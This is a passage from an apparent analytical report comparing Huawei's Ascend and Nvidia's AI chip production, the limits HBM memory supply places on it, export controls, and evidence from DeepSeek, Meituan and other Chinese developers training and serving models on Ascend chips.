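Epoch AI breaks the gap into the ratio of usable HBM and the ratio of computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

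- **2026:** 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- **2028:** 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

The first ratio falls because CXMT and XMC are expanding quickly from a very low base and should waste less of their output. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's output at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for the supply.

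The second ratio rises partly because Nvidia's chips get faster and partly because of how much memory each company puts in each chip. A 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory provides about 5.3 H100-equivalents per terabyte. Its successor, the 960, is twice as fast but has three times the memory, so it provides only 3.5. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have 256 gigabytes and reach 38 petaflops at 4-bit precision, or about 37 H100-equivalents per terabyte.

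That memory figure is one of the least certain inputs. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce and expensive. If each chip had a terabyte and ran at the same speed, Nvidia's HBM would supply about a quarter as many chips, and the 2028 gap would shrink from 100 times to roughly 25. Epoch AI's confidence intervals allow for such uncertainty, and the gap stays above 20 times even at their extremes.

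If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia and enough logic dies to go with it, it would trail Nvidia by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and nine in 2028. On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028. This partly reconciles Epoch AI with McGuire, because the controls on chipmaking equipment, which hold back the speed of Huawei's chips, matter more each year as CXMT expands. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory, but SMIC's wafer supply might then limit its output.

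### Smuggling, faster expansion and memory bandwidth

Even smuggling on a huge scale would not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would rise elevenfold, to about 11 million H100-equivalents, which is still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible.

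In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and devotes 30 per cent of them to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output would be about seven times as large even if it had not grown since 2028. This rough calculation relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. It suggests that a hundredfold gap could in principle fall to single figures within two years if Nvidia's output stopped growing, so the case for a lasting gap depends on Nvidia's continued growth as well as on Huawei's difficulties.

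Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure than arithmetic for decode, and Huawei does better on it. With Chinese HBM alone, its chips provide 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, which narrows the gap from 71 times to 32. By the same conversion, all 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 provide about 1.15 million H100-equivalents of bandwidth, or 5 to 6 per cent of Nvidia's, so Nvidia still leads by nearly 20 times on the measure that favours Huawei most.

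### Why the official forecast for 2025 was too low

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

The most likely reason for the miss is Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies and imported HBM. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low as a count of Ascends. It would have been a much more reasonable estimate of purely Chinese production, since they expected Chinese HBM to support not many more 910Cs than that even in 2026.

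Like Kessler's estimate, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a July 2025 Epoch AI article by Blablová and Rahman, pointed to low output. It cited a target of 400,000 and warned that actual production might be lower. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated. The same sources mentioned up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026, which is easily mistaken for a count of chips. McGuire assumed a count of 800,000 for 2025, which he intended to be aggressive, but it turned out to be about right.

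Forecasters have tended to underestimate Huawei. If Epoch AI's figure for 2026 were too low by the same factor of four, Huawei's output would be about 15 per cent of Nvidia's. Another error that large would require another large supply of parts that outsiders have overlooked, but Huawei has used up most of the supplies that led to the first underestimate.

### The roadmap of September 2026

In September 2025 Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward, the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third. The 970 is still due in 2028, and the 980 is due in 2029. 董 (2026) reported in *华为全联接大会* that Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said both 960 versions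 would double performance.

Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 petaflops for a Rubin and 2 for a 950. The change would cut that lead to just under nine times if the 960DT reaches 4 petaflops at the same 4-bit precision.

As long as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production, releasing the 960DT earlier gives Huawei better chips but not more total computing power, because each chip needs so much memory. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The HBM in 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Those would provide a third less computing power and a fifth less memory bandwidth in total, though each chip could hold a larger share of a model. Huawei has admitted that supply cannot keep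 up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Somala and Bye (2026) reconsidered Epoch AI's conclusion in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a week after the announcement. Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, rather than the fourfold gain Epoch AI's main analysis had assumed. Much of the improvement comes from optimising the chips for lower-precision arithmetic. They still concluded that Huawei would "almost certainly not" catch up by 2030. A simple calculation supports this conclusion. Even if all of the extra gain arrived in time for 2028 and needed no extra memory, the 100-fold gap in output from Chinese HBM would fall only to about 57-fold.

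Huawei also announced that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its SuperPoDs, which are large systems of connected Ascend chips. If each had the advertised maximum of 8,192 chips, the total would be over 8 million, several times Huawei's total production, so most must be much smaller. The SuperPoD that Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia omits other Chinese chipmakers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, as well as Google's and Amazon's chips. The two omissions may roughly cancel out. Huawei accounted for about half of the AI cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, by IDC's figures, so including the rest might double the Chinese total if their chips were as fast as Huawei's. Nvidia uses only about half of the world's HBM. If other companies got as much computing power from the remainder, the total outside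 China would also be nearly double Nvidia's.

Some of Nvidia's chips go to China or to data centres elsewhere that Chinese companies rent. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents a cluster in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. Grunewald, relying on SemiAnalysis, expected it to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, about as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The computing gap between Chinese and American developers is therefore smaller than the gap between the two countries' chip suppliers, although the US rule of November 2026 may widen the gap between developers again.

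ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips in use in China total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two teams reached nearly the same number, one from the supply of chips and the other from what Chinese models need for training and use, but they are confident only to within a factor of ten. If they are right, Nvidia makes about eight times China's stock in a single year, and Huawei's 2026 output would increase that stock by a little under a third.

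All these figures use peak speed, which overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's. A 910C has about 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed 60 per cent as well. If every Ascend fell short by the same proportion relative to Nvidia's chips, the gap in 2026 would be about 35 times rather than 26.

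## Evidence from use: training runs, live services and buyers' choices

### DeepSeek's failed run

The most damaging report about Ascend as a training chip concerns the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. After its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to use Ascends instead of Nvidia chips, according to three people cited in the Financial Times report *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends and ran into persistent technical problems. Even with help from Huawei engineers, the team could not complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

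The Financial Times's sources called these problems the main reason for R2's delay. Slow data labelling made the delay worse, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025). A week after the report, DeepSeek released V3.1, a different model optimised for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025). V4 followed in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion, both compatible with Ascend.

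If the three sources are right, one of China's strongest engineering teams could not switch from Nvidia to Ascend chips within a few months in 2025, even with Huawei's help. But we can't tell from one failed run how much was due to faults in the chips and how much to the difficulty of switching, since DeepSeek had tuned its earlier training code to Nvidia's hardware. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), critics at the time complained of instability, slow links between chips and weak software. Software can improve without new chips, so the case is weak evidence about what DeepSeek could do today. It also doesn't show that training a large model on Ascends was impossible, because Huawei reported doing so in 2025.

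### Training runs that finished

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), while thousands of chips exchange updates at every step for weeks. Post-training then adjusts the model, for example by having it generate many answers and reinforcing the good ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that most of the time in this kind of post-training goes to generating answers, which is inference. A chip that is good at inference can therefore handle much of post-training well and still be a poor choice for pre-training.

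Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascends. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. The team measured its efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) / combined peak speed of the chips

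Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or repeat calculations. The team reached 30.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for a baseline on about 4,000 chips. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second. The additional chips account for a factor of 1.5 and the higher utilisation for a factor of 1.6.

To reach 30 per cent, the team overlapped communication with arithmetic, temporarily moved intermediate results out of the chips' memory, and shifted the model's experts between chips as the load changed. It also used a simulator to search about 10,000 possible model designs for one that suited the hardware. Huawei made the chips, wrote the software, chose the design and reported the result, so the figure is closer to what specialists can achieve than to what a customer should expect.

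A much larger run comes from outside Huawei. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It described their memory as smaller than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800, from which Cunningham infers that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to:

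6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that this took about 33 days. The estimate uses Huawei's 30 per cent figure, so it does not confirm it. Meituan says the run never had to return to an earlier saved state, but has not disclosed its duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. The run is good evidence that Chinese chips can complete pre-training at this scale, though the model is well short of the frontier.

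The evidence from the training of DeepSeek's V4 is harder to interpret. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which strains memory and communication far more than adjusting a small subset. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on post-training V4 models on Ascends, lists both as obstacles, along with inefficient low-level code. However, DeepSeek had already done the expensive pre-training. Reuters has reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training, but has not established that this included pre-training. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

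A better test is due in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 the core training hardware for its V5 model, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, has eight to ten times the training throughput of a 950DT. A run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. That many 950DTs is about a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the final run may be only a fifth of a project's total computing. One or two favoured Chinese developers could probably get enough chips for training on this scale, but the whole industry could not.

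### DeepSeek's live service

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it runs on Ascend 950s to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers. It also released figures from two hours of operation, which TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, after which each user received about 138 tokens per second.

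Caching accounts for much of the short wait, so the 277 milliseconds is a poor measure of the chip's prefill speed. When a user continues a conversation or resends a long document, the service can reuse results it stored the first time, and DeepSeek's service did this for most input tokens. Processing 98,000 tokens from scratch in 277 milliseconds would require about 350,000 tokens per second for a single request. If the cache supplied 95 per cent of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, the required rate would fall to about 18,000.

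The 138 tokens per second is more informative about decode, but it is the speed for one user. An operator can make almost any chip seem fast by giving it few users, and the cost of the service depends on each chip's total output across all users. The closest available figure to that total is revenue. Each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). The article puts this at a third of what a top chip earns, based on public benchmark results for an unnamed competitor that it takes to be Nvidia's Blackwell. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT costs half as much as a B300, so it would earn about two-thirds as much per dollar spent on chips.

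No like-for-like Nvidia figure seems to exist yet. A benchmark and a live service differ in the length of requests, the share of cached tokens and the number of simultaneous users, any of which could change the ratio substantially. In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) promised in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, to test Huawei's chips against Nvidia's H200 and B200 in the same way. DeepInfer also supports Blackwell, so anyone with both kinds of chip can now attempt the comparison. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT. That agrees with 凤凰网's estimate, but neither is a like-for-like measurement.

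### How mature CANN is

Reports disagree more about Huawei's software than about its hardware. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran DeepSeek's V4 properly on its release day. AMD's software at first produced only one or two tokens per second per user. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only CUDA had worked on the first day. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, so this result may not hold for other companies' models.

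In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's software ecosystem mature and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use it by 2027 or 2028. Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade. Huawei has chips but, apart from its own Pangu team, no leading AI laboratory to prove that they work, while DeepSeek has the models but can't buy the computing power it needs. On 30 September, DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of much of its low-level code, including the routines for attention and for communication between chips.

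*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a much worse experience with some of the same models. Yu ran V4-Flash and a version that also processes images on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Getting them to work took twelve changes to Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. One fault corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. Under sustained load, chips failed with cryptic error codes, so Yu added a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six.

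Yu's study is a better guide than DeepSeek's service to what an ordinary customer faced in mid-2026, because DeepSeek can write its own low-level code and get help from Huawei, while Yu depended on the standard package. But Yu tested a single server with older chips and an early version of the software, on tasks that stress its weakest parts, and ran no matching test on Nvidia chips. Later releases have probably fixed some of the faults. Both models eventually ran correctly, and Yu concluded that engineering work, more than hardware, dominates the cost of using Ascends. DeepInfer should lower that cost for companies that serve DeepSeek's models, but less for companies whose models have different designs.

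### Making up for weak chips with many links

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread a model's experts across many chips, and every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer. Chips connected by slow links spend much of this time waiting. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 avoids this by linking its chips closely enough to work as one machine. It has five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 rack, each about a third as fast. SemiAnalysis judged that the larger number of chips more than makes up for their lower speed, and the system's peak arithmetic speed is roughly 1.8 times the rack's.

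Huawei uses more power and equipment to achieve this. CloudMatrix needs 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's rack to do the same amount of arithmetic, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also needs 14 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light, for each chip, or more than 5,000 in a full system. Cunningham's figures imply that each system draws about 550 kilowatts. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power matters less there than in America. The 950DT may also close much of the efficiency gap for inference. In Cunningham's model it uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, and a third as much as a 910C.

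The Ascend 950 SuperPoD extends the approach to as many as 8,192 chips. With 950DTs, it would match about 1,200 B300s in peak 4-bit arithmetic and about 4,100 in memory bandwidth, which again favours decode over training. Failures also become more frequent as systems grow. If each chip failed once in five years on average, Nvidia's 72-chip rack would have a failure every 25 days, a CloudMatrix every five days and a full SuperPoD every five hours. An inference service can often send requests elsewhere when a chip fails, but a training run usually has to stop and resume from its last saved state. Linking many chips can therefore make up for the weakness of each chip more fully in inference than in pre-training.

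### What buyers choose

Huawei shipped about half of the AI chips sold by Chinese companies in 2025, by far the largest share. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips that year, according to Cunningham, less than a fifth of Huawei's number. Huawei's lead is weak evidence of quality, because American export controls limited the alternatives and Beijing asked Chinese companies to justify even their orders for the weaker H20, according to SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*.

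Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips overseas, where they had more choice. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that these chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot's releases now slow to one a year, Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027.

Z.AI is already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it planned to release in November 2026. The US rule on remote access can't explain much of that delay, because it took effect only on 19 November, but it could push the release back further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. One person familiar with the matter blamed the existing delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, according to The Business Times. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta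 models for distillation* that Moonshot has switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

Moonshot's forecast is the more useful evidence about Ascend because it isolates the effect of losing overseas computing. If the company could get enough Ascends to do the same work, it would have no reason to expect its release cycle to double. The forecast doesn't show whether the problem is a shortage of Ascends or difficulty training on them, and both probably contribute.

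The largest buyers are changing their plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, though none of the three has settled the amounts. Much of the money may go to companies other than Huawei. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, ByteDance on its own designs, and Tencent on Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though Huawei should remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier.

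### Do the controls speed Huawei up?

Opponents of the controls can point to these budgets. Companies that would have paid Nvidia will instead pay Chinese chipmakers, which can invest the money in better chips and higher output. Some of the money is already reaching the memory industry. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, whose shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading, as Cunningham notes.

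Customers also improve Huawei's products. DeepSeek has published code that other Ascend users can adopt and is helping Huawei design future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. DeepSeek might have done little of this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Supporters of the controls can reply that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Half of Tencent's planned 30 billion yuan, or about $2.1 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, would buy about 105,000 950DTs at $20,000 each, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. AsiaOne's sources doubt that Chinese factories can keep up. The new rules also make it harder for other Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung, so more of them may compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC. Supply could be even tighter than estimated, since Epoch AI assumes that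 the 950PR needs no HBM, while Shan and Patel describe its memory as HBM.

In the short term the reply is stronger, because extra orders can't make up for the factories' shortage of dies and memory. Chinese cloud companies also expect their total AI investment to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Over several years, more revenue could pay for more factories, but the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly that can happen. Beijing was also steering companies towards Huawei before the November rule, so some of this demand would have existed without it.

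Better software avoids the supply problem by getting more work out of existing chips. The Pangu team's tuning raised utilisation by a factor of 1.6. If every Ascend gained that much and Nvidia's chips gained nothing, the 26-fold gap in output would shrink to an effective 16-fold. But Nvidia's software is improving too. In tests by Shan and colleagues, new software alone raised the B200's output per megawatt by about 1.7 times in the six weeks after V4's release.
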